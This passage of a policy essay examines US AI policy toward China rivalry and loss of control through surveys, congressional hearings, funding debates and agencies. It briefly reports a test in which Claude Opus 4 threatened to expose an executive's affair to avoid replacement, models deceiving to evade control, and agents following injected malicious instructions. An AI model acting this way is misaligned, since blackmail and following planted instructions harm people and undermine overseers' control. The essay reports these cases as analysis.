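IST found respondents through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Because this is a convenience sample, the results describe the people who answered, not the whole profession. Ninety-three percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. An artillery officer or a China analyst who rarely thinks about AI probably never received the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

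The low response rate adds to the problem. About 43 respondents, or 39 percent, put humans ceding agency among their top three threats. If none of the 239 invitees who did not respond would have ranked it that high, the share among everyone invited would be 12 percent. The true share is unlikely to be that low, but the survey results do not rule it out.

The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey. Defense Daily identifies it as the source of the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. IST was also already interested in the subject. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written that February, covers warning signs of losing control and shares two authors with the survey. Neither fact shows that anyone altered the results, and IST published the near-even split over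 speed, which does little to support a campaign to slow down. But a known funder may affect who agrees to take part, and researchers who study loss of control are likely to ask more questions about it.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of several security incidents in which AI systems broke through their limits. Respondents' concern about control is more impressive because it came before those disclosures. The same people might give higher numbers now.

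Even with these limits, the survey is good evidence against the claim that people in security who work on AI ignore loss of control. It does not reliably show how many officials share the concern, and it provides little evidence about what they do when keeping control of AI conflicts with competing against rivals.

### The Senate hearing of April 2023

Witnesses at a hearing speak under their own names, on a subject the committee has chosen, and often for an employer with something to sell. In 2021, NSCAI's commissioners testified about AI but did not mention AGI in their joint statement. On April 19, 2023, a few weeks after the letter calling for a pause, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on how AI could improve Pentagon operations.

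Senator Mike Rounds, its senior Republican, thought a pause was the greater risk because America's competitors would "leap ahead". He asked three witnesses whether other countries would ever agree to one. Jason Matheny, by then head of RAND, said a verifiable agreement would be "close to impossible". He also doubted that democracies would know how to use the time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days". Josh Lospinoso, who ran Shift5, a company that protects military vehicles and aircraft from hackers, said adversaries would keep going while the United States gave up its influence over the rules.

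Matheny wanted a licensing system for powerful models and wanted companies to report large training runs and computing clusters to the government. He also proposed research on chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards. He defended these measures mainly as protection against theft and misuse, though they could also help against misaligned AI. Asked what kept him up at night, he named new cyber and biological weapons, most likely built with stolen American models or American chips. He said the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity.

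He also wanted to explore ways to slow other countries' progress, such as corrupting their training data. That was almost two years before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage.

Sankar and Lospinoso talked about adoption and reliability. Sankar wanted the Pentagon to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries", and Lospinoso wanted money to make weapons ready for AI and secure against hackers. Both men's companies stood to gain from such spending. Sankar also warned that models seemed magical within their area of competence and became "moronic" just outside it, and Lospinoso described how a few dots on a stop sign could fool a self-driving car.

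Nobody at the hearing discussed misalignment, according to the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). Rounds, a pilot, came closest when he compared AI to an autopilot that also decides "where it wants to go". Sankar replied that current systems were tools and would have to earn their way to being agents. Senator Gary Peters, worried about jobs, told the witnesses he was "not like a robot apocalypse guy". Senator Joe Manchin, the chairman, most feared fabricated images and speeches, perhaps even a false declaration of war. Senator Eric Schmitt asked about Chinese surveillance and about Google's withdrawal from Project Maven.

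The witnesses' silence on AGI fits the common claim better than the survey does, but a hearing about Pentagon operations gave them little reason to bring it up. People can also oppose a pause without ignoring the danger. Two years later, Rounds introduced the bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI.

### Beall's two races

By June 25, 2025, members of Congress were themselves raising concerns about losing control of AI. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing that day titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". He said no AGI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe, and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher,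 calling the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had co-written the Gladstone report, argued to the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was a contest with China for economic, military and political advantage, which he wanted the United States to win. The second was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built.

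He divided his advice into three parts:

- **Protect:** stop China from buying, smuggling or stealing American chips and models. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.
- **Promote:** use deregulation and faster adoption to spread American AI at home and abroad, and get it to soldiers and intelligence officers.
- **Prepare:** set up a classified program to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons.

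If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, Beall wanted a narrow discussion with China about limits on superintelligence that both sides could verify. The two countries would still compete over everything else. He also asked for federal safety rules. Like Egan and colleagues, he used the history of nuclear power as a warning, arguing that sensible rules now could prevent an overreaction after an accident.

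Both races involve the same companies, chips and researchers. A faster model for the armed forces may also be a step toward superintelligence, so promoting American AI can leave less time to prepare. Beall told the committee that the two countries' relative speed mattered as well as their absolute speed. With federal rules in place, he said, the United States could still accelerate, and it could also stay ahead by slowing China down. That would protect the American lead, but it would leave more time to prepare only if someone chose to use the lead that way.

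Beall's proposal to begin talks when uncontrollable AI appears imminent is also risky. In the 2026 survey, only 39 percent of practitioners were confident that there would be reliable warning signs even before AGI, and governments that wait for a clear warning may have too little time left to negotiate inspections. Starting earlier would be safer, but Beall would have found that harder to propose to a committee whose purpose is competition with China.

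### What the other witnesses told the House

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning the race was necessary but not enough, because "we have to get safety right". He described an experiment in which the company gave its model Claude Opus 4 a job at an imaginary firm. The model read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some trials it threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark said models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this happen outside tests.

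He then used the result to make an argument about rivalry, saying, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The experiment supports only part of that. It showed that an American company could find the behavior and was willing to publish it, which is more than outsiders know about most Chinese models, but it did not show that the company could fix the behavior. Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because companies did this research openly and increasingly with the government. When Clark added that it could take a team a month to check a model for hidden behavior, Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

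Thomas Mahnken had the most conventional defense background of the three. He ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank Robert Work had joined in 2001. He thought the United States could lose to China by slowing down out of fear or by letting China steal its technology. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks, although in its 2017 plan the State Council had called for ways to assess and control AI.

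Mahnken did worry about one kind of accident, in which Chinese commanders trust an AI system's plan for taking Taiwan and start a war they could not win. Representative Zach Nunn, a Republican and former counterintelligence officer, replied that Americans could make the same mistake about their own systems.

Dusty Johnson, another Republican, asked the witnesses the survey's question about speed and safety. He thought the two conflicted and asked whether getting safety right could make the United States lose the race. Clark saw no trade-off so far and compared safety work to seat belts and airbags, which had made more people willing to buy cars. When asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken said, "Absolutely." Clark's comparison works for faults that put customers off, but less well for a model that behaves perfectly for its customers while hiding what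 it is doing from its makers.

Other members wanted both speed and limits. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Seth Moulton, also a Democrat, wanted to win the race too, but asked how to reach an agreement like the Geneva Conventions on the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken said the world was "so far from that".

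Ashley Hinson, a Republican, noted that several important figures at Anthropic had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy or in the Biden administration, and asked how the company handled possible conflicts of interest while helping to shape national policy. Clark answered that the company hired people from many backgrounds and had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on", but he did not describe any rules for handling such conflicts.

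## Whether officials, funders or companies made rivalry the priority

Representative Hinson's question about Anthropic's links to Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration was part of an argument that had been going on since 2023. Many critics think Washington has put competition with China ahead of other concerns about AI, but they disagree about who is responsible. Some blame AI companies, which wanted contracts and light regulation, while others blame wealthy donors, who paid for think tanks and fellowships. Former officials such as Tarun Chhabra say the government was responding to China, which implies that it would have done much the same without the companies or donors.

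### The case against the companies

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and two co-authors made a detailed case against the companies in "When the Chips are Down" (2026). Transformer, which Hashim edits, ran an article based largely on that paper. It describes a pattern that began soon after China's 2017 plan. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that the country would fall behind China if they limited American work on technologies like facial recognition. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

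According to the AI Now Institute, the technology industry used the same argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. That May the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the race without it.

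Other companies invoked China to sell their products. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and the day after President Trump's second inauguration he ran a full-page advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War". His company won a $249 million Pentagon agreement in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies had a financial motive to emphasize the rivalry, but these figures don't show that their sales pitch caused the spending, because the Pentagon had wanted this kind of software since Project Maven.

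Better evidence of influence would show politicians picking up the argument from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found something like this. Industry witnesses connected lightly regulated AI with American values, and several senators then took up the connection. But those senators may already have held that view before the hearings, and Senator Rounds said unprompted in April 2023 that competitors would leap ahead during a pause.

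Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the story of a race to superintelligence to officials and think tanks as well as companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him as writing that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, he added that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

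The companies can answer that an argument may be true even if they profit from it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could make it lose that lead (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks had invested in several AI companies, but independent estimates of the US lead are no larger than his.

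Abiri accepts that the competition is real and asks whether cutting safety rules would help win it. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by deregulation would soon disappear. A company could use the same figures to argue against even a short delay. Abiri argues more convincingly that many rules cause little delay, and that clear ones can speed up investment because companies know what they will be liable for.

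The companies also want different policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia calls the restrictions "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tighter controls. Nearly every company found the race useful, but they could not all have been pushing for the same policy.

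Transformer also has an interest in this question, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds the center where the article's writer is a resident journalist. The article discloses this funding. Although readers might expect it to blame companies and go easy on donors, it names Open Philanthropy, CSET and RAND among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

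### The case against the donors

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Some of its members are longtermists, who think protecting people in the distant future should be a priority and therefore worry about human extinction. Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) that longtermists had been quietly pressing the White House to take a harder line on China because they feared authoritarian governments would get advanced AI. He later wrote in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the October 2022 chip controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET.

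Davis wrote for a socialist magazine that opposes confrontation with China, but later reporting supports part of his account. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* reports that Chhabra and Jason Matheny had breakfast with Alan Estevez soon after he joined the Commerce Department to run export controls, and told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Estevez remembered the White House wanting to restrict more products than his department did, and several former officials said Chhabra's skill and determination were central to getting the policy through.

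Two former CSET staff members were therefore important to the controls, but this does not show that CSET directed the policy. While at CSET, Khan and Flynn had advised restricting chipmaking equipment first and continuing to sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, but the Biden administration's rule restricted both at once.

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) found that Horizon, a fellowship program Open Philanthropy had helped to start, had placed fellows with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led Schumer's work on AI legislation. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would make Congress worry about extinction and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, but they hardly mentioned China.

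Bordelon's most specific evidence concerned licenses for AI developers. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing plan to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND replied that he wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, and that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings.

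The other organizations also denied that donors directed them:

- **Open Philanthropy** said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows, and that many of the people it funds do not share its worries about catastrophe.
- **Horizon** said its fellowship did not pursue particular policies and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk.
- **CSET** said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.
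- **CNAS** said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources.

Horizon's denial needs some qualification, because a program can attract mostly people who agree with its founders without formally testing their beliefs. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also wrote that the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular view.

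Some critics suspected a financial motive, because Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and licenses might protect established companies from new competitors. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that the rules would mostly burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, disagreed and said that only a few companies could afford to comply. Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the idea that the donors wanted licenses to enrich Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing.

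Matheny's several roles make the question of conflicts of interest harder to dismiss. He joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 while running RAND. He also recommended licensing to Congress. RAND said that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses whether he might profit, but someone with no money at stake can still favor the policies of an organization he helps oversee.

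Senator Ted Cruz took up the complaint in July 2024 and opened an investigation, which he announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt and asked four agencies for lists of staff on loan from outside organizations. Agencies do not have to report such staff centrally. In his letter to the commerce secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he objected to Biden's executive order on AI and its requirement that developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters report to the government. He accused large technology companies of shaping policy "from the inside" to protect themselves from competition.

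Cruz based his account of the donors' influence on press reports, including Bordelon's, so his letter is not independent evidence. He also wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI staff at several agencies, but in Ben Buchanan's case, at least, the government had reimbursed Georgetown for his pay.

Davis accused the donors of pushing Washington into a race with China, while Cruz accused them of slowing American companies down. Both could be right, since Matheny supported both chip controls and licensing. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also points out that security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favor export controls. But if the same network promoted both causes, its influence cannot explain why rivalry became the priority.

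The Washington Examiner cautions in its report on Matheny and Buchanan that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared view does not show that it came from the donor. Chhabra had planned strategy at the National Security Council before he joined CSET, so his work on security policy predated Open Philanthropy's grant. Buchanan told the newspaper that throughout his career he had worked to ensure that America, "not China", led in AI and that the technology was safe.

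Funding can influence policy without changing anyone's mind, because it affects which experts officials can consult. If a foundation pays thirty researchers to study chips, officials can easily get advice about chips, but perhaps none about the risks of cutting China off. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly to counter what it saw as officials' excessive focus on technological superiority. If its money helped produce the strictest chip controls the United States had ever placed on China, that was a strange result given the grant's purpose, unless the people involved came to see a technological lead as a form of safety.

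### The case that officials were responding to China

The Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat for the first time, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The next year's defense authorization act barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

China had given cause for concern. In 2015, two years before Project Maven, its State Council published Made in China 2025, a plan to build up advanced industries. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* cites the plan as proof that China's leaders wanted to replace American AI chips well before any American controls. It also cites a Wall Street Journal review of purchasing records since 2020, which found that China's main nuclear weapons research institute had repeatedly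 bought American graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI.

Jake Sullivan's role also fits this explanation. In 2022 he organized an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might go, with outcomes that ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes the exercise, attributes the decision to impose tight chip controls to him, and connects that decision to a policy dating from the Cold War. Sullivan was the president's national security adviser and had a long career in foreign policy, so he did not need a fellowship to be heard.

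China's conduct explains why Washington competed with China better than it explains the way Washington did so. Commerce officials could see the same purchasing records as the White House and still wanted narrower controls. China's conduct also gives weak support to the idea of a race to AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer found no sign that Beijing had brought the country's compute under central control, as a national AGI project would require.

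### Securitization

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for turning a policy question into a matter of national survival. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed the idea in the 1990s. First, someone with influence describes an issue as a threat so serious that the normal rules should not apply. Then an audience, such as legislators, senior officials or the public, has to accept that description. If it does, different people may get to decide the issue, often more quickly and with less open debate. This can happen whether or not the threat is real.

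Copyright is a good example. Developers train language models on enormous numbers of books and articles, and many of their writers object. Normally a novelist who finds her books in a training set can sue. A judge decides whether the copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, and Congress can change the law after hearing from both publishers and programmers.

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that wider freedom to train on copyrighted material was a matter of national security. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought China into every policy it proposed. If officials accept this argument, a novelist's lost income looks small beside the danger of losing to China, and the White House and its security advisers gain a reason to intervene. They do not have to hear from the novelist before deciding, and they would be asking whether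 Chinese developers can use the same books rather than whether the copying is fair.

OpenAI had described copyright as a security issue, but this has little effect if judges and legislators go on treating it as a property dispute. People worried about loss of control can also present their concern as a security issue, as the Gladstone report did when it called for emergency powers over AI development.

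*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and concludes that securitization is the main force behind the comparison with the Cold War. It attributes securitization mostly to governments and policy commentators, who see that the same AI can serve civilian and military purposes. This supports the view that officials made rivalry the priority, though the line between officials and companies was never very clear. Eric Schmidt, for example, was chairman of Google's parent company when he began advising the Pentagon in 2016.

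### What came first

If CSET had started Washington's concern about China, the concern should have appeared after CSET opened in January 2019. Most of it appeared earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Robert Work's Third Offset treats China as a potential adversary |
| 2015 | China publishes Made in China 2025 |
| 2017 | Sam Altman tells intelligence officials that China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
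| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan |
| Late 2017 | The National Security Strategy treats China's rise as a military threat |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg uses Chinese competition as an argument against regulation |
| 2018 | Congress bars agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment |
| January 2019 | CSET opens |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

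Even the idea of cutting off chipmaking equipment was older than CSET's papers on it. According to MR Online (2023), a socialist website, the Dutch government stopped the chip equipment maker ASML from exporting its most advanced machines to China in 2019, after more than a year of American lobbying. If that is right, the lobbying began before CSET could have had much influence. The site is hostile to American policy and gives little detail, but the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei support the same conclusion.

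The dates suggest that companies had some influence. Altman was talking about a Chinese AGI project in the same year that China published its plan, and AI Now dates the industry's use of the arms race argument to the mid-2010s. But Work's circle started with concerns about Chinese missiles and worried mainly about losing a war. The evidence suggests that officials supplied the general concern about China and that people from AI companies were early promoters of the claim that China was racing to AGI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included several technology executives, was still leaving that claim out of its case in 2021.

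The order of events doesn't show who had influence. CSET might have found a government that was worried but had no clear plan, and given it one based on chips. Chhabra and Matheny's breakfast with Estevez makes this quite plausible.

### What changed after January 2025

The change of president is another test, because Matheny, McGuire, Chhabra and Buchanan were no longer in the White House. If these four were responsible for the chip controls, the controls should have become easier to change without them. If they were also responsible for the general fear of losing to China, that fear should have faded.

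The chip policy did change, though not immediately. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's export limits. The H20 was not one of the company's best chips, but it was very useful for inference, which means running a trained model. President Trump's Commerce Department first blocked sales of the H20 to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lobbied the president in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. The administration let the sales resume in the summer of 2025.

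Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration wrote to him that the decision was "a strategic misstep". Lutnick's wording also offended Beijing, where memories of the opium trade are still painful. Chinese officials told developers to avoid the H20, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether, according to Phenomenal World.

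Huang also wanted to sell China a weaker version of the B300, a much more powerful chip. When reporters asked about it in August, Trump said of Huang, "I think he's coming to see me again about that." The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes Huang as having found a way around the bureaucracy, and quotes an official from the first Trump and Biden administrations who said that export controls "aren't in vogue". The White House and the Commerce Department had disagreed under Biden over how many products to restrict, but now Huang, whose company stood to gain, could settle such questions with the president.

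In December 2025 Trump went further and approved licenses to export more advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Former Biden officials objected at once. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that their case depended on superintelligence being close, and that if it is not, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. The essay relied on the claim that AI progress had plateaued, which later progress in 2026 contradicted.

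Although the chip policy had changed, officials still talked about a race. The administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and wrote in the first line that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Biden officials had tried to beat China by keeping the best chips away from it, whereas Sacks thought that selling them could be a way to win.

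Democrats used the same language. Days after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, 2026). Buchanan and his former White House colleague Tantum Collins, by then out of government, subtitled their essay *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) "What America Needs to Win the Innovation Race".

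The turnover therefore suggests that individuals had considerable influence over particular policies. Chhabra and his colleagues helped create one chip policy, and Huang helped reverse part of it. They seem to have had much less influence over the general priority given to rivalry with China, which continued after a change of party and the departure of most of the people who had worked on the controls. Supporters of opposite policies could all invoke the race, so it mattered more to win the argument about what to do than the one about whether China was a rival.

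The test has serious weaknesses. Among the new officials, Sacks and Krishnan came from technology investing, and Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, came from Scale AI. If companies were behind the race story, it would probably survive the arrival of people from those companies. It would also survive if China's conduct were the cause, because that conduct had not changed. The continuity counts against the strongest version of the donor account, but it doesn't show whether companies or officials made rivalry the priority.

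Davis also defends the donor account. In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, he argues that the network outlasted Biden's presidency, pointing to Matheny's position at RAND and to a former co-author of Khan's who was still working on China in government. He suspects there are others whose names are not public, but this is hard to check. RAND can still present ideas to officials, but the people Davis names could not stop the H20 sales, so whatever influence they kept was weaker than what Chhabra and Matheny had inside the White House.

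The positions of companies and politicians were easier to distinguish in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down for safety, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that the United States could not stop AI development without losing its edge to China, and that companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reports this in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in China's state-run Global Times, citing Reuters for Johnson's remarks. When reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, also in the Global Times and based on Reuters.

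Some of the executives who had done most to spread the idea of a race were now asking to slow down. Politicians including Johnson and Trump cited the race as a reason to refuse, so they were not simply repeating what those executives wanted. But Amodei still wanted to protect the American lead, and other companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, had put more than $100 million into a political committee that opposes policies it thinks would help China.

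## What the government did about each danger

From 2018 to late 2026, Washington mostly used binding rules and large sums of money against China, and dealt with loss of control through research, voluntary tests and talks. An exception came in June 2026, when the Trump administration compelled an American company to withdraw its two best models. Three months later, Trump answered calls to slow AI down by pointing to America's lead over China.

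| Type of action | Rivalry | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022; limits on investment in Chinese AI since January 2025 | A duty to report on powerful models, October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Money | $39 billion for chip factories; $191 million for export control in 2024 | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024; small research grants |
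| Staff | China offices at the CIA (2021) and State Department (2022) | AI Safety Institute (2023) and its successor; a Pentagon committee on advanced AI (2026) |
| Testing | Comparisons of Chinese and American models since 2025 | Voluntary tests since 2024, mostly for misuse |
| Diplomacy | Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment | Statement on nuclear weapons (2024); channel for AI incidents (2026) |

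The columns overlap. Congress also wanted the chip factories for jobs, for example, and the China offices deal with much more than AI.

### Binding rules

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, part of the same defense law that created NSCAI. The act gives the Commerce Department permanent power to restrict exports, and people who deliberately break the rules can go to prison. In October 2022 the Biden administration used export controls to cut China off from the best AI chips. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced chips or certain AI systems.

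Congress passed no law requiring AI companies to keep control of their systems. In 2025, California passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which people lose control of a model. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations that would make its deregulatory approach permanent, according to *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (treeofwoe, 2026).

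Priorities explain only part of this difference. Officials had restricted exports to rivals since the early Cold War, so they had a law, a staff and a list of goods to start from. They can also measure a chip's speed, but there is no agreed measure of how controllable an AI model is, which makes it harder to write a rule about control that a court could enforce.

### Money and staff

The Commerce Department deals with both dangers, so its budget allows the fairest comparison. For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the department's export control bureau $191 million and let the department spend up to $10 million on a new AI Safety Institute. These figures only roughly measure spending on each danger, because the bureau polices many goods besides chips and the institute also studied misuse.

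The sums for competition were much larger. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help build chip factories, slightly more than NSCAI had recommended for chipmaking. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones. In 2025 it also signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, or twenty times the safety institute's first allowance.

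These ratios exaggerate the difference in priority, because a chip factory costs billions and a team that tests models doesn't. But $10 million is a small budget even for testing, since it would pay for forty specialists at $250,000 each and leave nothing for computers.

The government gave modest support to research on safer AI. In 2023, the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for it in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Officials therefore relied on the same donors for safety research and for some of their advice on China.

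The CIA opened a center for China in 2021, and CIA director William Burns wrote in 2024 that the agency had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China in two years. The AI Safety Institute was much smaller. Its director was Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who had advised the White House on economic policy, and its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) alluded to the institute's successor losing its top hire because the person's former employer was out of favor with the administration, though he gave no names.

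### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training the most powerful models had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

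The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so this rule was easy to apply. The threshold would have become less useful over time, as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations.

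The order also defined the models it targeted, giving three examples of dangerous abilities: helping people without expertise to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control therefore appeared in a binding federal rule for AI companies, alongside two kinds of misuse. But the rule only required companies to report, so a company whose tests showed that its model deceived people could release the model once it had told the government.

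Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order, and that December Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped draft it. People from the CSET network therefore worked on both the chip controls and the main federal measure against loss of control.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. The Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly but never finished that rule.

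### From the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside her department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The new institute's job was to write guidelines for safe AI and test advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release.

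The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that autumn. They tested the models' knowledge of biology, their ability to hack, their ability to write software and develop AI, and how well the companies' safeguards resisted attempts to get around them. Only the tests of AI development had much to do with loss of control, since people have less time to notice a problem if a model can improve AI by itself.

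In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of arranging voluntary tests with companies, but Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to compare American and foreign AI, look for hidden back doors in foreign models, and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

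Lutnick's list did not mention loss of control. CAISI showed its new interests that September when it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models performed worse than American ones, and software agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions slipped into their work. The tests were useful safety research, because an agent that follows strangers' instructions is not under its owner's control, and they also gave customers a reason to buy American models.

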